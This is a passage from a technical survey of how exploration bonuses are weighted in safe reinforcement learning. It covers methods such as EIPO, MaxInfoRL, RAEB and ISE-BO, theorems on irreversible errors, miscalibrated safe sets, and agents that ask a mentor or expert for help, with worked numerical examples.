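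A variant called ε-MaxInfoRL mixes the two aims throughout training. With probability ε_t the agent takes the action it expects to be most informative, and otherwise the one it expects to earn the most. Sukhija and colleagues analyse this rule for a simplified problem in which each round is a single choice with no later consequences. They show that the average loss approaches zero for common kernels if

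ε_t = t^(2a − 1), with a between 1/4 and 1/2.

The loss from exploring grows like T^(2a) over T rounds, and the loss from choosing wrongly grows roughly like T^(1 − a). These rates are equal when a = 1/3. The agent then explores with probability 10% at round 1,000 and 1% at round 1,000,000, for a total of about 15,000 explorations in a million rounds.

In simulated control tasks, ε-MaxInfoRL beat the standard algorithm it was built on. On a pendulum task, choosing an aim every 32 steps worked better than choosing one at every step, perhaps because reaching an unfamiliar state takes several consecutive exploratory actions. The method needs two complete sets of networks, one for each aim, and the designer still has to choose the schedule for ε_t.

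### EIPO

Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the weight according to how much the bonus reduces task reward. It trains two policies, a mixed one that maximizes task reward plus bonus and a task-only one that maximizes task reward alone. EIPO constrains the mixed policy to earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy.

A learned multiplier α enforces this constraint. The mixed policy maximizes the total of

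(1 + α) × task reward + bonus,

so the effective bonus weight is η = 1/(1 + α). After training the mixed policy for a while, EIPO updates the multiplier:

α ← α − k (task reward of the mixed policy − task reward of the task-only policy).

For example, suppose the multiplier α is 1, the step size k is 0.01, and the mixed policy earns 80 while the task-only policy earns 100. Then α rises to 1.2, and η falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If the mixed policy earned 120 instead, α would fall to 0.8 and η would rise to 0.56.

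The best possible task reward is unknown, so EIPO substitutes the reward earned by its current task-only policy. This policy and the one trained with the bonus take turns collecting data, and each learns from the other's experience. This works only while they behave similarly, so the algorithm limits how far each update can move one from the other.

A small navigation task shows how the multiplier α changes during training. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a spot at the top of a map, while coloured dots appeared in random places along a corridor at the bottom. The dots gave no reward but kept producing an RND bonus, and an agent that gave this bonus a constant weight did worse than one without any bonus. With EIPO, α fell during the first 500,000 steps, so the agent explored more. α levelled off as the agent found the reward, and rose after about a million steps.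 The EIPO agent earned more than either of the others.

On the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65% chance of outscoring an agent trained on task reward alone (confidence interval 62% to 67%), compared with 49% for RND with a constant weight. EIPO had a 59% chance of outscoring RND with a decaying weight. The multiplier rose over time in most games but fell in some, so no fixed schedule would suit both patterns. In Carnival, a late fall accompanied a jump in score.

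The results are less clear for the games in which exploration matters most. On the games where RND beat task reward alone, EIPO's average normalized score was 436 and RND's was 385, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (109 to 875 for EIPO and 86 to 757 for RND). EIPO's advantage over RND therefore comes mainly from avoiding harm in the other games. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used a different bonus, based on prediction error, possibly because the starting value of α and the step size need to suit the bonus.

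### MaxInfoRL's automatic temperature

EIPO reduces the bonus when it costs task reward. MaxInfoRL ties the bonus to the amount of information the agent has recently been seeking. It builds on Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent chooses actions at random but favours those with higher expected reward. MaxInfoRL adds the information gain I to the exponent:

π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a)/α + I(s, a) ),

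where Q is the expected total reward after taking action a and the temperature α controls how random the choice is. Suppose two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.8 and information gains of 0.1 and 0.5 nats. At α = 1, the agent picks the second, more informative action 55% of the time, compared with 45% if I is left out. At α = 0.1, the difference in reward dominates, and it picks that action only 17% of the time.

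The practical version gives randomness and information separate temperatures, α₁ and α₂, so α₂ plays the role of η. The policy maximizes

E[ Q(s, a) − α₁ log π(a | s) + α₂ I(s, a) ].

Algorithms of this type usually tune α₁ to keep the randomness of the agent's actions at a target level that depends only on the number of controls. Information gain has no such standard target, because the amount available depends on what the agent already knows. MaxInfoRL therefore compares the current policy's information gain with that of a target policy, a copy of the agent's policy that changes more slowly. If the target policy would gain 0.8 nats in some state, α₂ rises when the current policy would gain 0.5 and falls when it would gain 1.1.

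Both policies' gains are calculated with the same up-to-date model. When the agent learns about a place, the gain there falls for both policies, so α₂ need not change. α₂ rises when the agent shifts away from informative actions faster than the target policy does.

The noise level σ is the one choice the designer still makes that affects how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward and the penalty. The bonus is log(1 + σ_n²/σ²), summed over the outputs, where σ_n is the model's uncertainty. The experiments fix σ at 0.001. At that setting, if σ_n falls from 0.1 to 0.01, one output's bonus falls only by half, from 9.2 to 4.6 nats. If σ were 0.1, the same drop in σ_n would cut the bonus from 0.69 to 0.01 nats. Assuming too little noise therefore keeps the bonus high long after most of the useful learning is over.

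The main experiments compared MaxInfoRL with its base algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and with agents that used a constant weight, EIPO's rule or a separate exploration stage. MaxInfoRL had the best average over the simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. The differences were largest when Sukhija and colleagues penalized large movements, which can lead an agent to stay still and never discover the task reward. SAC struggled with this movement penalty, especially on two of the three tasks. On the third task, swinging up a pendulum, MaxInfoRL effectively solved the problem within 10,000 steps.

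The agents with a constant bonus weight or EIPO's rule also did poorly on these tasks. EIPO quickly reduced its weight to zero, whereas MaxInfoRL's stayed above zero. EIPO had succeeded on Atari, and the penalty for movement probably explains the difference. An agent that stays still avoids this penalty, so at first any exploring policy earns less than a still one, and EIPO responds by cutting the bonus. The agents with a separate exploration stage did better than EIPO, but Sukhija and colleagues had tuned the length of that stage by hand.

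MaxInfoRL also improved on SAC when RND replaced the information gain, but by less than with information gain. This suggests that the benefit comes partly from the tuning rule and partly from the choice of bonus. The method trains an ensemble of models only to compute the bonus, which adds computation. Its guarantee that the average loss approaches zero covers only the simplified problem where actions have no later consequences.

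### Scaling the bonus by remaining resources

A fixed weight on the bonus also doesn't account for how much of a limited resource the agent has left. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*, study robots with a limited supply of electricity or of goods to deliver. With ordinary exploration bonuses, these robots used up their supply early and could then no longer try the actions that mattered. For example, a car would unload its goods on the lower slopes of a mountain and reach the top with none left to deliver there.

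Their resource-aware exploration bonus (RAEB) multiplies a surprise bonus by

(remaining supply + α) / (initial supply + α),

where α controls how strongly the robot saves. For deliveries, α was a quarter of the initial supply, so the factor falls from 1 with a full load to 0.6 with half a load and 0.2 with none. For electricity, which every action uses, α was 2.5 times the initial supply, and the factor never falls below 0.71.

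With a four-legged delivery robot, RAEB reached an average return of 11.13 after 100,000 steps. None of the other methods exceeded 5.65 after a million steps, including one that rewarded information gain and a Lagrangian method that penalized resource use. RAEB performed similarly on average for bonus weights from 0.05 to 0.5. When a reward for the remaining supply was added to the exploration bonus instead of multiplied by it, the agent barely beat random actions on this task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in scale between the two bonuses, which is again the problem of weighting one term against another.

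RAEB doesn't learn an unknown constraint. The robot always knows how much of its load is left and cannot unload when empty, so no policy can break the limit. The surprise bonus is also a poor measure of information, because it keeps rewarding outcomes that the robot already knows to be random.

The same scaling could apply to a cost budget, provided the agent observes each cost as it occurs. With a limit of 25, an accumulated cost of 15 and α = 6.25, the factor would be 0.52. The agent would explore less as it used up its budget, but it could still exceed the limit if the bonus remained large enough.

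### Capping the bonus

Another option is to limit the bonus to a fraction of the reward it accompanies. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, do this when training language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A program rewards the model for a correct final answer, and the bonus encourages the model to try unfamiliar lines of reasoning. The total reward for a response is

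r + ω_t min( |r|/κ, αB ),

where B is the average of −log probability over the words or word fragments in the response. B is high when the response is one that the model considered unlikely. The weight ω_t falls during training, α scales the bonus, and κ sets the cap.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω_t = 1, α = 1 and κ = 4. An unfamiliar response with B = 0.69 would reach the cap of 0.25, while a familiar one with B = 0.11 would stay below the cap.

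| | Unfamiliar response | Familiar response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Wrong | −0.75 | −0.89 |

The total reward is highest for unfamiliar correct answers and lowest for confident mistakes. With these settings, the cap prevents any wrong answer from earning a positive total, however surprising it is. A second version uses disagreement among several estimates of the expected reward as its bonus and caps it in a similar way. Dai and colleagues report an improvement of about 3 points over standard training on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

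Neither bonus measures what the model has learned about prohibitions. The first bonus would reduce the penalty for a response that broke a rule in an unusual way from −1 to −0.75, even if the model had already learned the rule.

A cap would prevent the bonus from fully offsetting the penalty for a violation, as long as ω_t is below κ. With a penalty of 5, κ = 4 and ω_t = 1, the bonus could offset at most 1.25 of the penalty, however surprising the violation was, and this limit grows in proportion to ω_t. The cap also has a serious drawback for constraint learning, because a step with no reward and no penalty would get no bonus. A rover taking readings at the edge of its safe set usually gets neither, so the cap would remove its incentive to take them.

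### Keeping the bonus inside a safe set

A hard safe set prevents the bonus from outweighing the penalty, because the agent may take only certified actions and η affects only which of those it prefers. A cell with p = 0.1 stays off limits whether η is 1 or 1,000. However, the agent never learns about such a cell if it could investigate it only by entering. The protection also depends on the accuracy of the model that certifies the actions.

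ISE-BO, by Bottero and colleagues, combines a safe set with a choice rule that has no η. The agent searches for the highest value of an objective f, subject to a separate unknown constraint s. Each reading gives noisy values of both. ISE-BO takes the next reading at the safe point that maximizes the larger of two quantities: the information about whether some other point is safe, as in ISE, and the information about f*, the highest value of f that the agent can safely reach. Both are in nats, so the agent can compare them directly.

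For a single guess at f*, the information about the optimum is

θφ(θ) / (2Φ(θ)) − ln Φ(θ), with θ = (f* − μ(x)) / σ(x),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. The gain is 0.69 nats if the predicted value at x equals the guess, 0.32 if it is one standard deviation below and 0.08 if it is two below.

Suppose a reading at the edge of the safe set would yield 0.11 nats of information about the safety of a point outside, and a reading in the middle would yield 0.32 nats about the optimum. ISE-BO first measures in the middle, where it gains more information. If this halves the standard deviation there without changing the mean, another reading there would yield only 0.08 nats, so ISE-BO measures at the edge next.

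Bottero and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of points, a version of this rule eventually certifies the safe optimum and reduces the uncertainty about its value below any chosen level. On 50 random problems where f and s were unrelated, ISE-BO did about as well as SafeOpt. An agent without the safety term, which chose points inside the safe set only for information about the optimum, did very poorly because its rule did not favor measurements near the boundary. Across these problems and 50 more where f and s were the same function, removing that agent's restriction to the safe set made violations roughly 100 times as frequent.

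ISE-BO gives a nat of information about the safety of a remote, useless point the same weight as a nat about the optimum, even though the two aren't equally valuable. Only the safety formula accounts for noise, so the formula for the optimum can overstate how much a noisy reading would reveal. Bottero and colleagues note that the comparison works best when the objective and the constraint have the same scale.

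### A bonus for information about the constraint itself

Perhaps no published deep reinforcement learning method adds a bonus for information about the constraint itself to the task reward. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, is close, but it rewards uncertainty about the dynamics. ReQueST measures disagreement about which steps a person would call unsafe, but uses it to choose what to ask, not to reward the agent's actions. HORIZON adds information gain to the task reward, but the information is about relics and game parameters.

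HORIZON's formula would need little change to reward the agent for mapping a constraint. HORIZON tracks the probability b(v) that a relic is at each place v, and its bonus includes the fall in the entropy of b(v). For a constraint, b(v) would be the probability that v is forbidden. With camera images, an ensemble of networks that predict the cost could supply the uncertainty instead.

It is still an open question how to weight such a bonus, because most of the evidence comes from tasks without an unknown constraint. The experiments on EIPO, MaxInfoRL, SOMBRL and CDE had no cost limit, and those on RAEB used robots with known limits. Adding a penalty could change how the tuning rules behave.

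How EIPO adjusts the bonus would depend on whether the penalty counts as part of the task reward. If it does, each violation lowers the mixed policy's return relative to the task-only policy's, and EIPO cuts the bonus, perhaps before the agent has learned enough to benefit. If it doesn't, a violation that leaves the task reward unchanged won't cause EIPO to cut the bonus.

MaxInfoRL could work against the penalty. Suppose the penalty weight λ rises and the agent starts to avoid an informative but risky cell. The target policy changes more slowly and still favours the cell, so the current policy gains less information than the target. This raises the bonus weight α₂, and the bonus for entering the cell grows just as the penalty begins to take effect, until the target policy catches up. A hard safe set would avoid this conflict if both policies could choose only certified actions.

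## What can go wrong during training

### When violations are the only evidence

If an agent can discover a constraint only by violating it, changing the bonus weight cannot prevent the violations needed to learn it. Suppose a map has 100 cells, each independently forbidden with probability 0.05, and the agent must enter a cell to learn its status. An agent that learns the status of every cell will commit 100 × 0.05 = 5 violations on average. The bonus affects the order in which the agent visits the cells, but not this average. The agent gains 28.6 bits in total, at an average of 0.17 violations per bit, and has a 0.6% chance of finishing without a violation.

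The agent can reduce the expected number of violations by leaving some cells untested. If its task involves only 20 cells, it expects one violation. Correlation between cells also reduces the number. If the map consists of ten regions of ten cells, and all the cells in a region have the same status, the agent needs to enter each region only once and expects 0.5 violations. It still incurs 0.17 violations per bit, but has only 2.9 bits to learn.

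When cells are correlated, the most informative order of visits may not be the safest. Suppose 127 cells lie in a row, every cell beyond an unknown boundary is forbidden, and all 128 possible positions of the boundary are equally likely. An agent that can enter any cell directly gains the most information by starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. It finds the boundary in 7 entries, of which an average of 3.5 are violations. An agent that enters the cells in order from the safe end needs about 64 entries on average but commits at most one violation.

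The robot can use other evidence to learn about some cells without entering them. Suppose a camera classifies each of the 100 independent cells correctly 80% of the time, and the robot enters only those marked as allowed. The expected number of violations falls from five to one, but the robot also stays out of 19 allowed cells. Measured safety values and questions about hypothetical behaviour can reduce the number of violations further.

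These counts apply only if the robot survives its violations. If the first violation destroys it, the robot enters about 20 of the 100 cells on average and learns nothing about the rest.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent which explores thoroughly enough will eventually destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself. The theorem applies to agents that must learn to act optimally in any environment with computable probabilities.

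The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value converges to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over time converges to zero. Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap where every action earns nothing counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

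The theorem also assumes that the true environment has "no heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1, so the agent never reaches a state where it receives near-maximal reward forever. The environment may still give the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often.

A strongly optimal agent must repeat every computable course of action, for any fixed number of steps, infinitely often from every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tries one only ten times, although the opportunity keeps recurring. Another computable environment looks identical up to this point but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh try. If the agent never makes that try, it remains far from optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the definition of strong optimality. The same argument applies after any number of tries.

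An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed course of action would cause the event with probability above some ε > 0. After n separate tries, the probability that the event hasn't happened is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this bound is 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.005% after 10,000. It converges to zero, so with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, an agent that can no longer reach it is hardly better off. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world almost always has some way to destroy itself. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about situations that recur in a positive fraction of steps.

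A fading information-gain bonus doesn't avoid this result. BayesExp and Inq, two of the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, explore to gain information about the environment. They explore less and less often but never stop for good. For comparison, an agent that tries a dangerous action with probability 1/t at step t averages only about 14 tries in the first million steps, but the expected total grows without limit. If the probability were 1/t², the expected total would never exceed 1.65.

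A bonus falls outside the theorem if the agent can stop exploring before it has ruled out every possible improvement. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that does this. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 forever after, but there is a 50% chance that it never switches to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would then have an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying, although it may miss a permanent reward.

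An agent with a finite bonus for information about a constraint can stop exploring for the same reason, once the remaining information is worth less than the reward it would give up. An agent confined to a safe set also gives up the guarantee of optimality in every environment. The theorem doesn't cover either agent, but that doesn't make them safe, since entering a bad state even once can be fatal.

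*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) placed an agent in a gridworld with walls, slippery ice and lava that ended the episode. The agent explored for 10,000 steps without a task reward. Over five runs, the version that sought information gain discovered the most states, but it often died by slipping into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. The version that sought empowerment never died because it stayed at its starting position.

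Adding the two bonuses improved the ratio of discoveries to deaths. The agent explored most of the map but left uncontrollable places once it recognized them. The effect was weaker for a second agent, which learned its own representation of the map from images.

The bonus in this study rewarded information gain about the dynamics, and the exploration reward contained no penalty for lava. The results therefore apply only to such a bonus used without a safe set or a penalty. The agent also restarted after each death, so it could keep learning from places that would have ended a real robot's training.

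### When the safe set is wrong

A safe set protects the agent only if the model used to certify it is sound. Suppose an agent models a safety value with a Gaussian process, and values below zero are forbidden. The correlation between two points at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the safety value can change. The agent assumes ℓ = 2, but the correct value is 1. It starts with a prior variance of 1 and takes one reading of 2, with a noise variance of 0.25.

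| Distance from the reading | Standard deviation the agent calculates | Risk the agent calculates | Risk with the correct kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 1.1% | 12.4% |

With a confidence width of 2, the agent certifies all three points. With the correct kernel, it would not have certified the last one. A bonus for uncertainty makes this mistake worse because it sends the agent to the certified point with the highest standard deviation, which is the point at distance 1. The risk there is nearly 12 times the agent's estimate.

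An overconfident ensemble has the same effect. Suppose the cost limit is 1, and the networks predict a cost of 0.4 for some action and disagree by a standard deviation of 0.1. With a confidence width of 2, the pessimistic estimate is 0.6, so the agent treats the action as safe. If the real errors are typically four times the disagreement, the estimate should have been 1.2, which is over the limit. Another action with the same predicted cost and a disagreement of 0.02 would have a corrected estimate of 0.56, so the agent could have taken it safely, but the bonus favours the first action because the networks disagree more about it.

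Old data can become misleading when the environment changes. If a dry floor becomes wet, a robot's earlier measurements of its stopping distance no longer apply, but the posterior variance of a standard Gaussian process stays low wherever the robot took them. The robot continues to treat the same states as safe and gets almost no bonus for checking them again. Prediction error would rise as soon as the robot slid further than expected, but the robot might already have hit something by then.

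In one measured case, the cart-and-pole test by Bottero and colleagues, violations were more than twice as frequent as the model allowed. The test didn't compare this method with random selection from the same safe set, so it doesn't show how much of the excess came from seeking informative points.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, ran driving agents for 1,000 episodes on one simulated route, then moved them to another with different roads and unfamiliar vehicles such as buses and fire engines. Both a standard agent and FNI-RL, an earlier method that learns to predict danger, succeeded less often on the new route, collided more and ran more red lights. Neither agent certified its actions in advance, so this is evidence about learned policies and risk estimates, not about formal safe sets.

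An agent can check its model's calibration without waiting for violations. If the model is right, about 4.6% of new readings should fall more than two standard deviations from the prediction, where the standard deviation includes noise. If 15% do, the agent should widen its confidence intervals. Readings at the edge of the safe set are especially useful for this check, but the agent has to take them before it knows whether the model is right there. The check also can't detect changes in places the agent hasn't revisited.

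### Too much caution

Wider intervals and larger penalties reduce some of these risks, but they can also stop the agent from learning. Suppose the reward is 50 for reaching a goal and −50 for falling into water. An untrained agent that falls in on 90% of its attempts averages −40, so it does better by staying where it is. But then it never gets the practice that might reduce its falls to 2% of attempts and raise its average to +48.

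Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed this behaviour in four versions of the island navigation task. After early failures, a standard agent learned to expect a low reward everywhere, even far from the water. It moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended. When the agent also received its distance to the nearest water, it learned to tell risky cells from safe ones, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

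An agent usually has to learn this safety information for itself. Mani and colleagues train a network to predict how many steps separate a state from an unsafe one. The network outputs a probability for each range of distances up to a fixed horizon, and the agent receives these probabilities along with its usual observations. The training data include episodes from the agent's earlier policies, so the network also learns about states the current policy avoids.

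They added this network to several existing algorithms. The table gives average results over five runs for one of them, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to satisfy the cost limit at every update.

| | CPO | CPO with learned safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Pen manipulation: final return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Pen manipulation: failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving: final success rate | 9% | 47% |
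| Driving: total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |

The driving results varied widely, with a spread of 34 percentage points around the 47% success rate. Even so, better information about risk improved both safety and task performance. When Mani and colleagues gave safety a higher priority, through a larger initial penalty multiplier or a tighter cost limit, every agent they compared had fewer failures but worse task performance.

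This method has no exploration bonus, and it still needs violations to learn. The network learns which states are close to danger from episodes that ended in a violation, and the agent with the network still dropped the pen thousands of times. The network can also miss dangers beyond its fixed horizon. The start of a long one-way track to an unsafe state would look safe, even though the agent could no longer turn back.

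### After the bonus has gone

A bonus for measuring near the constraint boundary might teach an agent a habit of going there that persists after the bonus is removed. This is a conjecture that no published test seems to have examined. It is plausible for a neural-network policy because, if a route along the boundary and a route through the middle of the feasible region earn the same task reward, removing the bonus gives the agent no reason to switch. An agent that replans at every step would have no such habit, but it might still choose the boundary route because it has better data there.

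A bonus for exploring near a constraint boundary might still affect how close agents go to danger after the bonus is removed. Mantiuk and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained agents with exploration bonuses and then tested them in new environments with only a task reward, but they compared the rewards the agents earned rather than how close they went to danger. A direct test would train matched agents with and without a boundary bonus, remove the bonus, and compare the agents' distance from the boundary and their violations over time.

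### Asking a mentor

An agent doesn't have to enter dangerous places to learn about them if someone more knowledgeable can act for it. In Mentee, an agent that Cohen and colleagues present as an alternative to asymptotic optimality, all deliberate exploration consists of handing control to a mentor. Mentee estimates how much it would learn, about both the environment and the mentor's policy, from watching the mentor for m steps. Its probability of handing over control is a weighted average, over different values of m, of

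min( 1, ηV_m / m ),

where V_m is the expected information gain, including recent estimates of it. Here η sets how readily Mentee defers to the mentor. It isn't a bonus weight, because the information is never part of the reward. If η = 0.1 and Mentee expects to gain 4 nats from two steps, the term for m = 2 is 0.2. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximizes expected task reward alone.

Mentee's prior has finite entropy, which limits the total information the agent can expect to gain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's probability of deferring to the mentor converges to zero and that, in the long run, its value is at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that the priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

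Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 grid where an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Its mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps, which would be a substantial demand on a human, and the rate fell slowly. The theorem doesn't guarantee safety when Mentee acts for itself, since it may misjudge a place it has never seen and enter a trap. Mentee's long-run guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, compares policies from the agent's current position.

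*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the total risk over a run of T steps. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities close to the mentor's. The agent never observes the probabilities. It can only ask the mentor what to do, and it assumes that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If two situations are a distance D apart, using advice from one in the other adds at most L × D to the risk, for some constant L.

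Even under this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes the safe action in each section independent of the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0025%, but there are about 450,000 of them, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

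The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if no mistakes were catastrophic. The agent then follows a standard learning algorithm but asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm proposes. As the number of steps T grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation.

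Both rates are slow when n is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps reduce the share of requests to 10% if n = 1 but only to 72% if n = 10. To halve that share, the agent would need 64 times as many steps if n = 1 and about 4 trillion times as many if n = 10.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this approach to task reward. If an agent must choose between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, no algorithm can guarantee the right choice without help or prior knowledge. They prove that, under similar assumptions about learnability, an agent with a mentor can come close to the mentor's average reward while asking for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, even with infinitely many states and no resets.

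The comparison starts the agent and the mentor in the same state and lets each follow its own path. An agent that falls into a trap early therefore keeps losing reward relative to the mentor, even though it could still count as asymptotically optimal. The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, because the agent learns to match the mentor's level of safety and reward.

### Treating unfamiliarity as a warning

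The signals that usually earn an exploration bonus can instead make an agent more cautious. Hu and colleagues do this in a driving method called SAGE, which they published in August 2026. A set of neural networks predicts the next state and the probability of a safety violation. From these predictions, SAGE calculates a number it calls fear,

F = b × predicted cost + (1 − b) × predicted uncertainty,

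where b is between 0 and 1. An expert takes control when F exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on curiosity, which is the error in the model's prediction of the next state:

threshold = τ_max − ρ (τ_max − τ_min),

where ρ rises from 0 to 1 as the prediction error rises. With τ_max = 0.8 and τ_min = 0.4, the threshold is 0.76 in a familiar place where ρ = 0.1, and 0.44 in an unfamiliar one where ρ = 0.9. At a fear of 0.5, the car keeps control in the first place and hands over in the second. With an ordinary prediction-error bonus, the second place would have attracted it.

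SAGE also trains the car to imitate the expert's actions during takeovers, giving more weight to actions it estimates to be better than the car's own. In the test with the changed route, fear and takeovers rose immediately after the switch, then declined as the car learned. SAGE's success rate fell much less than those of the standard agent and FNI-RL.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues used 500 recorded traffic scenarios, 100 of them for testing. They also created more dangerous versions in which, for example, other vehicles cut in suddenly. The table shows test results averaged over five runs.

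| | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic | Success, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

A small wheeled robot trained with SAGE reached its goal in all 80 trials across four indoor courses. HG-DAgger, which also learns from expert interventions, succeeded in 70, and the standard agent in 47. The baselines didn't include SAGE with a fixed threshold, so the results don't show how much the curiosity signal contributed beyond expert help and the fear estimate.

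Hu and colleagues describe the uncertainty term as epistemic, but it is the average of the spreads that the networks predict, not the disagreement between networks. If one network predicts a stopping distance of 10 metres and another predicts 30, each with a spread of 1 metre, the term is 1 metre despite the 20-metre disagreement. Fear could therefore be low in the unfamiliar places where the car needs help. Prediction error may lower the threshold there, but only after a surprising step. Random events also produce prediction errors, so noise that would attract an agent with an exploration bonus could cause unnecessary takeovers in SAGE.

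Hu and colleagues acknowledge that faulty sensors or very unusual situations can distort the fear signal and cause late or needless interventions. They also note that expert help takes resources and can make early training more conservative. Some of those resources go into producing the expert. On the second route, the expert was a policy already trained there with standard reinforcement learning, so SAGE's lower collision rate doesn't include any crashes from that training.
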